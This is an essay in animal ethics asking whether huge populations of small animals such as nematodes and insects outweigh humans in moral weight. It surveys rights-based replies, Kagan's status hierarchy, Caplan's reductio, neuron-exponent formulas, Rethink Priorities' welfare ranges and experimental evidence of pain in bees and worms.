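Birch argues in his reply, *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* (2026), that anyone committed to ahimsa would look for a peaceful solution first, and that conflicts between humans offer so many peaceful options that we are unlikely ever to exhaust them. This makes the killing of the million children very unlikely, but it doesn't explain why it would be wrong if every peaceful option had failed. Birch also concedes that Gandhi may have decided too quickly that killing dogs was necessary. Many Indian cities now catch, neuter, vaccinate and release strays.

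Birch has a better reply on robust rights. Outside exceptional cases, a single insect poses only a minor risk to anyone's health or food supply, and the risk is substantial only when we add up the effects of huge numbers of them. If we may kill every member of a population because of their combined effect, we aren't treating each of them as having a right to life. We would never accept this reasoning for killing people. Critics of dominance often object to adding up insects' tiny interests. Birch argues that anyone who takes individual rights seriously must also object to adding up the tiny risks that insects pose to us.

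In a conflict of rights, Pepper would compare the interests at stake, and he suggests that suffering or death may be less bad for an insect than for a being with a more complex mind. This leaves open how the number of insects matters, since protecting one child may mean killing a great many mosquitoes. If the mosquitoes' weaker claims add up, enough of them will outweigh the child's, and large populations will take priority again. If they don't, Pepper needs a principle that explains why, such as limited aggregation.

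O'Brien (2026), in *Ethics for a tragic world*, raises a different problem for Gandhi's view: duties of care don't scale to large numbers of people. A subsistence farmer who kills insects to feed her family is clearly fulfilling a duty of care. She may have a weaker duty to the rest of her village. But if she sells her crops to thousands of strangers, it is hard to see how she has a duty of care to each of them. The same is true of an aid worker who hands out malaria nets. Either their work is wrong, or a general duty to do good is enough to justify killing insects. That duty might also justify testing vaccines on animals, but Gandhi abhorred such experiments.

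O'Brien adds that limiting care to people we know could lead to more harm. A family may swat mosquitoes indefinitely, but a research group may not modify mosquitoes to make them sterile, even if this would kill fewer insects in the long run. Similarly, villagers may spray their fields, but they can't afford to build indoor farms that keep insects out.

Birch concedes that O'Brien is "pretty much right" about scale. He thinks Gandhi would have accepted the consequence and condemned modern industrial economies, in which strangers feed one another. Birch calls this a bitter pill and would like it to be false. Gandhi's view therefore keeps insects from outweighing humans mainly in small communities, and gives much less support to the large public health programmes that motivated the insect challenge.

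O'Brien suggests instead thinking of humanity as a single agent with a duty to care for all sentient beings. Individual farmers and aid workers would then be acting on humanity's behalf. He denies that this amounts to maximising good consequences, since humanity could accept large losses to avoid harming individuals. But if insects are sentient, they make up most of those in our care. We would need a further principle to decide how much care humans should get, and the size of each population might again matter.

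In *The ‘insect challenge’*, Hurn and Badman-King (2026) would rather reduce harm than work out how to justify it. They describe Skanda Vale, a religious community in Wales that practises ahimsa and tries to compensate for the harm it does by caring for people and animals. Birch answers that nobody can avoid the question of justification, because anyone who promises to reduce harm "as far as possible" has already decided that some reasons outweigh it. Skanda Vale, for example, gives its rescued animals worming drugs that are highly toxic to dung beetles.

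Rights not to be harmed also don't settle whom to help, which is a large part of the problem. When a nematode starves in the soil, nobody has violated its rights. A donor choosing between a charity for people and one for wild insects may not be harming anyone either way. Someone can believe in robust rights and still think the donor should go by total welfare, so vast numbers of minimally sentient systems could still dominate choices about whom to help.

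### Ranking beings by moral status

Many people think that a human counts for more than a mouse, even when both would feel the same amount of pain. The philosopher Shelly Kagan developed this idea in the 2019 book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan contrasts it with unitarianism, the view that everyone who matters morally has the same status and that similar harms therefore count equally. On Kagan's hierarchical view, animals matter but have a lower status than people, and some animals have a lower status than others.

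The basic argument is that beings matter morally because of features that come in degrees, such as the capacity for welfare and the ability to set and pursue goals. Without a special reason to think otherwise, we should expect beings with more of these features to count for more.

Kagan also argues from fairness. Many people think we should give priority to the worst off. A mouse's life contains far less welfare than almost any human's, so if mice had the same moral status as people, this principle would imply that we should help mice first. Kagan finds that implausible. The problem would be worse with minimally sentient systems, because they would have both overwhelming numbers and the priority given to the worst off. A unitarian can avoid this result by giving no extra priority to the worse off.

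One formula Kagan discusses calculates the value of an individual's welfare by multiplying the amount of welfare by the individual's status. An animal's moral weight is then its welfare range multiplied by its status, instead of its welfare range alone. A unitarian might object that this counts the capacity for welfare twice, because that capacity raises both the welfare range and the status.

The formula is still additive, so it prevents dominance only if status falls steeply enough. If a nematode's expected welfare range is one millionth of a human's, humans outweigh nematodes in total only if a nematode's status is less than 1/54,000 of a human's.

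Kagan suggests dividing beings into only a handful of levels of moral status. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, people are at the top, animals such as great apes, dolphins and squid are one level down, and insects and spiders are at the bottom. For nematodes not to outweigh humans in total, status would have to fall by a factor of about nine at each level, assuming that there are six levels with nematodes on the lowest, that the factor is the same each time, and that a nematode's expected welfare range is a millionth of a human's. A great ape's pain would then count for only a ninth as much as the same pain in a human. If a nematode's expected welfare range is a thousandth of a human's, the factor rises to 35.

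Such steep drops fit poorly with Kagan's belief that animals count for far more than we ordinarily recognise. Most of the drop could come near the bottom, since the levels needn't be evenly spaced. But Kagan calls the theory a sketch, and anyone who wants to use it to block dominance has to give an independent reason for spacing the levels that way.

Rank can also affect rights. In the book, Kagan argues that we may override a right when enough is at stake, and that it takes less to override the rights of a being with lower status. This explains why we may kill a fish to save a human, and it could explain why treated nets are permissible even if mosquitoes have rights.

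If moral status depends on mental capacities, the hierarchy that stops insects from outweighing us could also place some beings above us. Kagan calls this possibility humbling but not unacceptable, and argues that superior beings would still have strong duties to us. A few AI systems could be among them if they had much greater capacities of the relevant kinds. A reader commenting on Caplan's post *Ethics and Insecticide* similarly says that people who tie moral worth to intelligence would find it inconvenient if the smartest AI counted for more than they do.

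We could avoid this by saying that status stops rising once a being reaches the human level. Kagan considers a version of this idea when discussing why people with slightly different abilities should have equal status, but finds it hard to see what would be special about the range of abilities that humans happen to have. Kagan prefers to answer that we should use a few broad levels because finer distinctions would be too demanding for us. That puts ordinary adults on the same level, but it doesn't rule out a higher level for beings far more capable than us.

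Kagan accepts that a hierarchy based on abilities would rank humans with severe cognitive impairments below other humans. He gives them some extra status because they could have been people in the philosophical sense, meaning beings with advanced mental abilities, but they would still rank lower. Many people will find this ranking harder to accept than the possibility of superior beings.

### Can common sense refute the importance of insects?

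The economist Bryan Caplan uses insects to argue against concern for animals in general. If animal suffering is morally important, he argues, then insect suffering is too, and ordinary activities such as driving a car or building a house are monstrous. He considers this absurd, so he concludes that animal suffering can't be very important and that how bad suffering is depends heavily on the intelligence of whoever suffers.

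Caplan is willing to include even smaller animals. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club Replies, Part 5*, he answers "Plausible" to a reader who points out that there are 57 billion nematodes for every human and imagines that we could be causing them massive suffering for trivial reasons.

An earlier version of Caplan's argument, in a 2016 Econlib post, relied on how activists behave. Even strict vegans drive cars and live in houses, so he inferred that they don't really believe killing insects is wrong, and that it probably isn't. The philosopher Michael Huemer, a vegetarian, replied in *Huemer on Ethical Treatment of Animals (Including Bugs)* that Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves was no evidence that slavery was right. Some people also do try to live by the principle, such as Jain ascetics, who sweep the ground in front of them to avoid stepping on insects.

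In the later *Reflections on Ethical Vegetarianism, Part 1*, Caplan considers the principle that it is wrong to cause enormous suffering to build a swimming pool, which implies that it is wrong even if only ants suffer. He finds the principle somewhat plausible, but he is much more confident that building the pool is fine, so he rejects the principle. He says he is following Huemer's own advice to start from concrete cases and make theories fit them.

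Huemer objects to Caplan's replacement for the principle. In *The Huemer Graph*, he plots how bad pain would have to be at each level of intelligence on Caplan's view. The line is almost flat up to cows, rises about a millionfold between cows and humans, and then flattens again, so that neither Einstein nor a clever alien counts for much more than an ordinary person. Huemer thinks people would find this shape obvious only if they already wanted to eat cows and be safe from aliens.

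A smaller discount wouldn't justify factory farming. *Huemer Replies on the Ethical Treatment of Animals* estimates that people slaughter about 50 billion land animals a year for food. Even if an animal's suffering matters only a thousandth as much as a human's, factory farming is as bad as torturing 50 million people a year.

Huemer proposes instead that pain is worse the more conscious it is, and that simpler animals are less conscious. In a conversation with the blogger Matthew Adelstein, published as *Ethics and Insecticide: The Transcript*, he says that insects might be a millionth as sentient as we are, or not sentient at all. He hopes they aren't sentient, but says he doesn't know. Even if each insect had only a millionth of our capacity for welfare, insects together could still outweigh humanity.

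Adelstein defends the importance of insects by arguing that if the world were strange, our duties would be too. In *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, Adelstein imagines scientists discovering that every square inch of wall is a separate being in unbearable agony. Adelstein says we would then have strong reasons to live in tents, and that it would be silly to reply that the walls' pain can't matter because everyone knows houses are fine. Huemer gives a similar example in which bacteria turn out to be highly intelligent and conscious, so taking antibiotics wipes out a civilisation.

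A reader commenting on Caplan's swimming pool example pointed out that most of us came to think crushing ants is harmless while assuming that ants feel nothing. If we give up that assumption, we can't use the old judgment as evidence that their pain doesn't matter. This is a good answer to Caplan's appeal to driving and building houses, since few people have considered what these activities might do to insects that can suffer.

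It doesn't answer someone who has taken the insects' pain into account. Adelstein attributes to Caplan the view that saving one person from agony is much better than saving a trillion bugs from agony, a comparison that explicitly includes the bugs' pain. Adelstein blames this view on scope insensitivity and our lack of empathy for small, strange-looking creatures. He asks us to imagine being surrounded by 100 million starving beings with insect minds and human bodies. This may correct for our dislike of how insects look, but it could also mislead us, because it's hard to picture a human body without imagining a human mind.

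Adelstein also claims that the only surprising premise is a factual one, that insects have most of the world's expected suffering. But that premise already assumes that suffering can be measured on a common scale and added up, and giving insects priority assumes that expected value should guide us. These assumptions look harmless in the talking point about walls because each square inch certainly suffers as intensely as a tortured human. If each square inch instead had a 1% chance of feeling a millionth of that pain, it would be much less obvious that we should move into tents, even though with enough walls the expected total could be just as large.

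A successful reductio shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Caplan rejects the importance of animal suffering, but he could instead deny that insects are sentient, give them much less weight, or deny that their suffering adds up. Any of these would let us keep our concern for pigs and cows. Huemer points out that factory farming could be wrong even if killing insects isn't, because farm animals are more intelligent, probably suffer more, and would be far easier to spare.

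The conclusion that Caplan finds absurd may not follow. Adelstein thinks most insects have bad lives, so driving and building houses could be good if they reduce the number of insects. Caplan replies that, by this reasoning, exterminating bees would be good even if it caused mass famine among humans. This is a stronger reductio than the one about houses, because the famine would still horrify us after we remembered that bees might suffer. But the reasoning assumes that bees' lives are bad and that their total suffering outweighs ours. Anyone who rejects the extermination can deny either assumption and still care about a pig in a factory farm.

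## How fast moral weight falls as minds get smaller

Anyone who compares populations by adding up welfare has to decide how much less a small brain counts than a large one. This choice affects the result far more than errors in the population counts do. The estimate of the number of soil nematodes is probably right to within a factor of ten, but the moral weights that different rules assign to a single nematode can differ by a factor of more than a million billion.

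### A formula based on neurons

Grilo uses one short formula for every animal:

weight = (neurons / human neurons)^*a*

The power *a* is the neuron exponent. An animal with a hundredth of a human's neurons counts for as much as a human if the exponent is 0, a tenth as much if it is 0.5, a hundredth as much if it is 1, and a ten-thousandth as much if it is 2. The result is an expected welfare range, so it already accounts for the chance that the animal isn't sentient.

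Grilo then multiplies the weight by the number of animals and by the quality of their lives. People get a quality of 0.885, because the average person loses the equivalent of 0.115 healthy years to disability each year. All the soil animals get −0.25, which is a guess. In 2018, three other researchers put the life of a "wild bug" at −0.42. The neuron counts for nematodes, mites and springtails are still the chatbot's guesses.

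The table shows the yearly welfare of each population as a multiple of the human total. The last column follows from the same inputs.

| Population | *a* = 0.19 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Farmed animals | −52 | −2.5 | −0.04 |
| Wild birds, mammals and fish | −6,240 | −376 | −4 |
| Soil ants | −155,000 | −2,980 | −5 |
| Soil termites | −260,000 | −3,770 | −4 |
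| Soil springtails | −4.8 million | −29,200 | −8 |
| Soil mites | −8.3 million | −39,500 | −7 |
| Soil nematodes | −405 million | −902,000 | −48 |
| All soil animals | −418 million | −977,000 | −72 |

Grilo's best guess in the post was an exponent of 0.5, which makes the suffering of soil animals almost a million times as large as human happiness. Grilo now prefers an exponent of 1, which cuts the ratio to 72. The totals for soil animals are negative only because Grilo guesses that their lives are bad on balance. If their lives were slightly good, at +0.25, the totals would be just as large but positive.

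Farmed animals count for very little in the last column because they have so few neurons in total. Grilo's summary puts their total at 1.87 times the human total, but the rows of the post's table add up to 1.87% of it.

### The exponent at which humans draw level

Total capacity for welfare doesn't depend on the guess about quality of life. Let *P* be the number of small animals per human, and *r* the number of neurons in each as a fraction of a human's. If humanity's total capacity is 1, theirs is *P* × *r*^*a*. The two are equal when

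*a* = log(*P*) / −log(*r*)

On Grilo's figures, nematodes outnumber humans by 6.04 × 10^10 to one, and each has 2.79 × 10^-9 times as many neurons as a human. The break-even exponent is the ratio of the base-10 logarithms of these two figures, ignoring sign, which is 10.78 / 8.55, or 1.26. At any lower exponent, nematodes have more total capacity than humans.

Other tiny animals could dominate total moral weight even if nematodes didn't count. The break-even exponent is 1.23 for ants, 1.20 for springtails and termites, and 1.19 for mites. These animals are less numerous than nematodes, but their larger brains almost make up for it. Someone who excludes nematodes therefore still needs nearly as steep a rule to keep humans ahead of ants. The five groups together have more capacity than humans up to an exponent of about 1.32. In Grilo's full model, they outweigh humans only up to 1.24 or 1.25,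 because the model assigns their lives a value of −0.25, which is closer to neutral than the 0.885 it assigns to human lives.

Changing the other inputs has little effect on the result for nematodes. With a tenth as many worms, the break-even exponent falls to 1.14, and with 100 neurons per worm instead of 240, it falls to 1.21. So it hardly matters that the neuron count came from a chatbot. The result for ants is less secure. If there are 2 × 10^16 ants with 100,000 neurons each, their break-even exponent is 1.08.

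### What an exponent above 1 means

An exponent above 1 means that each neuron adds more weight in a large brain than in a small one. With an exponent of 1.26, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the weight by 2.4, and splitting a brain into two working halves would reduce the total weight by about a sixth. The same split would halve the total with an exponent of 2 and increase it by 41% with an exponent of 0.5.

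The same rule has to apply to larger animals. The next table shows how many animals of each kind equal one human in moral weight under different rules, including one that makes weight proportional to the logarithm of the neuron count.

| Rule | Cows | Chickens | Ants | Nematodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 4.6 |
| *a* = 0.19 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 11 | 42 |
| *a* = 0.5 | 5.4 | 20 | 590 | 19,000 |
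| *a* = 1 | 29 | 390 | 340,000 | 360 million |
| *a* = 1.26 | 69 | 1,800 | 9.5 million | 60 billion |
| *a* = 2 | 820 | 150,000 | 120 billion | 1.3 × 10^17 |

Weighting by the square root (*a* = 0.5) or the logarithm can look moderate when applied only to farm animals. The square root makes a cow worth just under four chickens, but it also gives the world's soil ants about 60,000 times the total capacity of its chickens. Anyone who finds the ant result absurd has a reason to doubt the square-root rule for cows and chickens too.

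Rules that make moral weight fall steeply as minds get smaller also have awkward results. At the break-even exponent for nematodes, it takes 1,800 chickens to equal one person. With an exponent of 2, one elephant counts for nine people, unless we leave out most of its neurons.

There is still a case for a steep rule. A single neuron presumably feels nothing, so feelings must come from the way neurons work together. A reader commenting on Grilo's post argued that capacity for welfare arises from the links between neurons, and that a nematode's 302 neurons are too few. Soil nematodes have 169 times as many neurons in total as humans, so humans would have more links in total if the average human neuron had more than 169 times as many links as the average nematode neuron. To conclude that humans also have more total moral weight, we would have to assume that every link adds the same amount.

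Moral weight may fall only slowly as minds get smaller, because the strength of a feeling may depend on its role in the animal's mind, such as how much of the animal's attention it takes up. A nematode might have only one or two kinds of feeling and still have them intensely. But if only the role matters, a mind with a billion times as many neurons as ours could not feel anything more strongly than we do, which is also hard to believe.

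### Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges

The research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to estimate welfare ranges from what animals can do instead of from brain size alone. *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) presents the resulting estimates of how intense the pleasures and pains of eleven farmed species, from pigs to silkworms, can be relative to ours. To treat these estimates as welfare ranges, Fischer has to assume, among other things, hedonism and a symmetry between pleasure and pain.

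Duffy explains the method in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. Researchers collected evidence on traits that might affect how much an animal can feel, and graded each species on each trait from "likely no" to "likely yes". A program converted the grades into probabilities, so that a "lean yes" became a number between 50% and 75%. It then simulated each animal 10,000 times, using these probabilities to assign traits at random. Each time, it added up the animal's traits, counting those the team was most confident about five times as much as the others, and compared the total with that of humans, who were assumed to have every trait.

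The team used eight models to turn these sums into welfare ranges. Some divided the animal's sum by the human sum, while another cubed both sums first, which makes differences between species much larger. The team also included a 28% chance that welfare depends on how fast a light can flicker before the animal sees it as steady. They then multiplied each result by the probability that the animal is sentient and gave the eight models equal weight. A final version added neuron count as a ninth model.

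In that version, the median is 0.51 for pigs, 0.33 for chickens, 0.07 for bees, 0.03 for shrimps, 0.014 for black soldier flies and 0.001 for silkworms. These are expected welfare ranges, since they include the probability of sentience. They are also very uncertain, and the middle 90% of results for shrimps runs from zero to slightly more than a human's.

Grilo fitted the neuron formula to a later set of these estimates, from a book by Fischer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the formula is a straight line through the human point, and its slope is the exponent. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.188 and explains 78.6% of the variance in the estimates. At that slope, one animal needs 209,000 times as many neurons as another to have ten times the weight. The medians in Duffy's table imply somewhat higher exponents for small animals, such as 0.26 for shrimps, but these are still far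 below 1.26.

There are two reasons to doubt this apparently strong evidence for dominance. First, none of the eleven species is a nematode, and the black soldier fly larvae in Grilo's table have almost 50 times as many neurons as a nematode. Second, extending the line that far gives a nematode an expected welfare range of about 0.025. Rethink Priorities put the average probability that such a worm is sentient at only 6.8%, so for the expected value to be 0.025, a sentient nematode would need a welfare range of about 0.36, roughly what the project gives a sentient chicken.

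The method also makes very low values almost impossible. The team converted a grade of "likely no" to a probability between zero and 25%, or 12.5% on average. An animal with that grade for every trait would get about an eighth of the human score in the simplest model, before any discount for doubtful sentience. Cubing would reduce this to about one five-hundredth. Both figures are far above one part in 60 billion, so the estimated moral weights fall slowly partly because of how the team scored animals.

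Other choices push the estimates down. If nobody knew whether a species had a trait, the program treated the trait as absent, which lowers the scores of rarely studied animals. Duffy warns that the ranges cover uncertainty within the method but not uncertainty about the method itself. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* adds that the team had to use its own judgment to choose the models, the traits and the weights for both. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* describes the figures as the best available but "placeholders".

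### Does the number of neurons matter at all?

In a report for Rethink Priorities, Adam Shriver argues that neuron count should not be the only measure of moral weight. It isn't even a good measure of how much information a brain can process, which also depends on how far apart the neurons are, how many connections they have, how fast signals travel between them and how soon a neuron can fire again. Some of these factors favour small brains.

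One of three arguments Shriver examines for using neuron counts is that more neurons mean more intelligence, and more intelligence means more moral weight. But few people think pain matters more in a more intelligent human. Intelligence may even make suffering milder, since a person in pain can take comfort in knowing that it will soon end.

Another argument is that more neurons produce more feeling. One study found that people who are more sensitive to pain have a thicker cortex in one region. Other studies found the opposite, that people with less brain volume in areas associated with pain had more pain. Scans show more activity in some regions when people are in pain, but researchers can't yet reliably identify pain from a scan alone. Shriver thinks the pattern of activity matters more than the number of active neurons.

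The remaining argument is that an animal needs a certain number of neurons for each ability that matters to welfare, so animals with larger brains should have more of these abilities. Bees are a problem for this argument because they have small brains but still play, adapt flexibly to new tasks and recognise an object with one sense after encountering it with another. Shriver would rather test animals for such abilities directly and use neuron count as one measure among several.

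These are good reasons to distrust the formula, but they don't show that it gives small animals too much weight. If the number of neurons is a poor guide to the strength of feelings, nematodes might feel much less than we would expect from their 240 neurons, or much more. Shriver makes a concession to the last argument that does favour humans. Pain seems to require at least some representation of the body, some way of registering intensity and some connection to behaviour. All of this takes neurons, and a nematode may not have enough.

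### Cut-offs below which weight is zero

If there is such a minimum, the smooth curve is wrong below it, where weight is zero. But a low cut-off wouldn't prevent dominance. Grilo considers one at the level of a shrimp, which Grilo takes to have about 86,000 neurons. That would exclude nematodes, mites and springtails but not ants and termites. On Grilo's inputs, with an exponent of 1, those two groups still have about nine times as much welfare as humans in absolute terms, and with an exponent of 0.5 they have almost 7,000 times as much.

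A cut-off at 150,000 neurons might exclude ants as well, since measured counts for ants are lower than the 250,000 Grilo uses. The cut-off would have to be close to a million to exclude honeybees, whose abilities are among the best evidence that an insect can be sentient.

Even a cut-off that excluded every insect might not give humans the most total weight. Grilo's figures include 10^15 wild fish with 10 million neurons each, which together have 14 times as many neurons as all humans. The break-even exponent for fish is about 1.29, slightly higher than for nematodes. Fish aren't small minds, so if they outweighed humans, that wouldn't be dominance in the original argument's sense. But someone who adopts a cut-off because it seems obvious that humans have the most total weight would also need a reason to discount fish.

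We also don't know whether there is a cut-off below which capacity is zero. Grilo thinks weight might well fall much faster than the formula implies once brains get small enough, but keeps the formula because nobody knows where this would happen. If we are 90% confident that nematodes are below a cut-off and otherwise trust the formula with an exponent of 1, their expected capacity is a tenth of 169 times humanity's, or about 17 times humanity's. Humanity's capacity is greater only if we are more than 99.4% confident. With an exponent of 0.5, we would need to be more than 99.9999% confident.

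The formula gives organisms without neurons a weight of zero. Grilo considers this too low and speculates that microorganisms may matter even more than soil animals.

### Averaging over exponents

Nobody knows the right exponent, and averaging over several gives an answer that depends on the unit of moral weight. This is the two-envelopes problem, which led Tomasik to reject averaging moral views.

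Suppose we have 10% credence that the exponent is 0.5 and 90% credence that it is 2. Nematodes have 3.2 million times humanity's total capacity if the exponent is 0.5, but humanity has 2.1 million times theirs if it is 2.

We can start by fixing the weight of a human at 1. A nematode is then worth either 5.28 × 10^-5 or 7.8 × 10^-18, and its average weight is

0.1 × 5.28 × 10^-5 + 0.9 × 7.8 × 10^-18 ≈ 5.28 × 10^-6

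Multiplying by 6.04 × 10^10 nematodes per human gives nematodes a total of about 320,000 times humanity's.

If we instead fix the weight of a nematode at 1, a human is worth either 18,900 or 1.28 × 10^17, and the average is

0.1 × 18,900 + 0.9 × 1.28 × 10^17 ≈ 1.16 × 10^17

Dividing by the same 6.04 × 10^10 nematodes gives humanity a total of about 1.9 million times theirs.

The two calculations differ only in the unit of value. When a human's value is fixed at 1, the second exponent makes a nematode worth almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the first exponent. When a nematode's value is fixed at 1, the second exponent makes each human enormously valuable, so nearly all of the average comes from the second.

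Even if each small animal counts as a single mind, humans have the most total moral weight only if weight falls steeply as minds get smaller. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik notes that weighting in proportion to brain size isn't steep enough, because insects have more neurons in total than humans. Weighting by the square of the neuron count would be steeper.

Averaging works well when something fixes the unit. Tomasik imagines that pleasure is the rate at which neurons fire in certain parts of the brain, and that scientists have measured a human's pleasure at 1. Two elephants together are equally likely to have 0.5 or 2. Their expected pleasure is 1.25, so creating them would be better than creating the human. The human is also equally likely to have half or twice as much pleasure as the elephants, but averaging in elephant units would be a mistake, because the human's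 level is known and only the elephants' is uncertain.

### Can we settle on a unit?

One solution is to treat moral weight like the elephants' pleasure and hold the human value fixed across theories. We know what pain is like from our own case, and a new count of human neurons wouldn't change how much a headache hurts. Theories about brain size are then competing guesses about how much of the same thing other animals have. On this approach, nematodes dominate by 320,000 to one.

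In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024), Derek Shiller defends Rethink Priorities' estimates against Tomasik's objection. Shiller agrees that some ways of averaging across theories are wrong but denies that the project uses them.

A commenter on Shiller's post objected to treating the value of human experience as fixed. The commenter imagined a human and an alien who each fix the value of their own kind's experience, and who each conclude that the other's kind matters more in expectation. The reply was that this disagreement isn't strange, because each knows only what its own experience is like, so they have different evidence. The commenter then imagined someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain and is about to find out what they are like. This person doesn't yet have any experience of their own to use as a unit.

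The human unit is more convincing if both exponents are hypotheses about the same feeling than if they reflect different ideas of what matters. Someone might be drawn to a steep rule because they value making plans and understanding the world, which nematodes can't do, and to a gentle rule because they value pleasure. They would then need to know how much a human's plans are worth compared with a human's pleasure, and fixing a human's total value at 1 on both views assumes an answer.

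For disagreements about values, Tomasik prefers a moral parliament. With the credences above, the faction that favours an exponent of 2 has 90% of the seats and puts humans first. The other faction has 10% and might direct about a tenth of the resources to nematodes. It could get more by bargaining, if a small loss to humans would greatly benefit nematodes. Nematodes would have some claim on our help but wouldn't dominate our priorities.

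It would be simpler to act on the view we find most likely, which here uses an exponent of 2 and puts humans first. We could also rescale the views to have the same variance (variance normalisation), so that neither dominates because of its choice of unit. In a choice between helping humans and helping nematodes, we would then follow the view with 90% credence.

The philosopher Gustafsson shows that both methods can lead us to make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series, according to every theory we have any credence in. Something like this could happen with the simpler method. Suppose that on Monday we favour the steep rule, and do a little good for humans while greatly harming nematodes. On Tuesday new evidence makes us favour the gentle rule, so we do a little good for nematodes while greatly harming humans. Under both rules, refusing both times would have been better.

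Taking the median avoids the choice of unit, because the ranking is the same whether we measure moral weight in human or nematode units. The median exponent in the example is 2, so humans come first. Averaging the exponents also avoids the choice of unit. The average is 1.85, which puts humans ahead by about 110,000 to one. With averaging, nematodes would be ahead only if we had at least 49% credence in the exponent of 0.5. But both methods abandon expected value and can ignore a real chance that nearly all the world's suffering is in the soil.

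If the right exponent is a fact about how strongly animals feel, it is hard to avoid using the human unit. Then nematodes dominate even if we have only a very small credence that moral weight falls slowly as minds get smaller. A credence of more than about 1 in 3 million in an exponent of 0.5 is enough, even if the rest goes to an exponent of 2.

This also explains why critics find it hard to bring Rethink Priorities' estimates down. In the discussion of *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly*, a defender of the project pointed out that even 20% credence in animals having no welfare range would not cut its estimates tenfold. Grilo agreed that it would cut them by only 20%, but worried that the weights given to the models were close to arbitrary. That is a serious problem for a result about nematodes, because a model can easily be given 10% credence for being one of several on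 a list, when we have no evidence to determine whether it deserves 10% or one in 10 million.

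## How likely the smallest animals are to feel anything, and whether small chances should decide

Some of the best evidence that small animals can feel comes from bees, which are neither the smallest nor the most numerous. The evidence is weaker for nematodes, which make up most of the total number. An argument that relies on nematodes' numbers therefore depends on how likely they are to feel anything and, if that chance is small, on whether a small chance should decide what we do.

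### Signs of pain in insects

Scientists long doubted that insects feel pain, partly because some insects reportedly kept walking, feeding and mating after severe injuries. But nobody had measured whether an insect tends a harmed part of its body until Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) tested 82 bees in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*. They briefly touched one antenna of some bees with a soldering iron heated to 65°C, touched other bees with an unheated iron, and left the rest alone.

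In the next two minutes, bees in the heated group spent an average of 6.7 seconds grooming the touched antenna and 0.8 seconds grooming the other. In the unheated group the averages were 1.2 and 0.6 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the effect of the heat was brief. Over the full 25 minutes of filming, bees groomed the touched antenna more than the other whether or not the iron had been hot.

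Grooming could still be a reflex. Frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords move a leg roughly towards the spot where someone hurts them. Gibbons and colleagues reply that the bees groomed the exact site, and that signals from the antenna go straight to the brain. This is good evidence that the brain is involved, but brains also control many unfelt reactions.

*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that found behaviour harder to explain as a reflex. The researchers let 41 bees choose between feeders of two colours. Feeders of one colour always held a 40% sugar solution, and the researchers heated them to 55°C halfway through the experiment. The others stayed cool and held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% sugar, depending on the bee. When both colours held 40%, the share of visits to the heatable feeders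 fell from 50% to 30% once they were hot. Bees were more willing to accept the heat when the cool feeders held weaker sugar.

The bees also learned to recognise the feeders by colour or position. They landed without drinking an average of 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last. So they were weighing a remembered reward against remembered heat, which takes more than a local reaction to a hot surface. Gibbons and colleagues call this consistent with a capacity for pain, but not proof of one. An older study, *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, had suggested looking for both wound-directed grooming and trade-offs as signs of pain before researchers found them.

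Fruit flies normally don't react to capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot. In *Drosophila pain sensitization and modulation unveiled by a novel pain model* (2023), Jang and colleagues bred flies with the human capsaicin receptor in the neurons that detect harm. When these flies sipped capsaicin, they ran about and rubbed and pulled at their mouthparts. Flies raised on food containing capsaicin starved to death. The experiment is strong evidence that signals from these neurons can override even hunger. It's weaker evidence of feeling, because a system that felt nothing could also give such signals priority.

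*Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* reports lasting pain-like states in the ant *Lasius niger*, including responses to normally harmless stimuli. Among insects, researchers had previously studied such states only in the fruit fly. The review *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* describes an experiment in which gabapentin, a drug that reduces pain responses in vertebrates, changed how cockroaches reacted to heat. But the review leaves open whether cockroaches feel pain.

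Birch classes adult insects as sentience candidates, meaning that they have a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and that we know enough about them to design precautions. Birch thinks the findings on bee behaviour probably extend to other insects, because all adult insects have a central complex, the brain region most likely to support this behaviour. This argument covers ants, but it doesn't directly cover larvae, or the mites and springtails that make up most of the arthropods in soil.

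In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) argue that an animal feels a stimulus only if its brain is aware of its own processing of that stimulus. They think this awareness requires specialised circuits that predict the processing, so an animal without them would feel nothing, however much its behaviour resembled ours. Because this is one of many competing theories of consciousness, it gives us a reason to lower the probability that very simple animals feel anything, but not to set it to zero.

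### What a worm with 302 neurons can do

The worm *C. elegans* has short-term and long-term memory, and can learn associations involving taste, smell and temperature. Biologists once assumed it was too simple to learn, which the philosopher Kristin Andrews disputes in a 2024 article that Grilo (2025) quotes in *The Conscious Nematode*. Morphine changes how quickly the worm reacts to heat, and the effect depends on the dose. If it is hungry enough, the worm will cross a noxious area to reach food.

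Researchers often judge such evidence against a list of eight markers of pain or sentience. The table compares the markers that Gibbons and colleagues credit to adult bees, ants and wasps with those that Andrews credits to *C. elegans*. Both use essentially the same list. The table omits two markers, which neither tally includes.

| Marker | Bees, ants and wasps | *C. elegans* |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that detect harm | Yes | Yes |
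| Brain regions that combine information | Yes | Yes |
| Painkillers change its responses | Not counted | Yes |
| Trades harm against reward | Yes | Disputed |
| Tends the harmed spot | Yes | Not counted |
| Learns from harm or reward | Yes | Yes |

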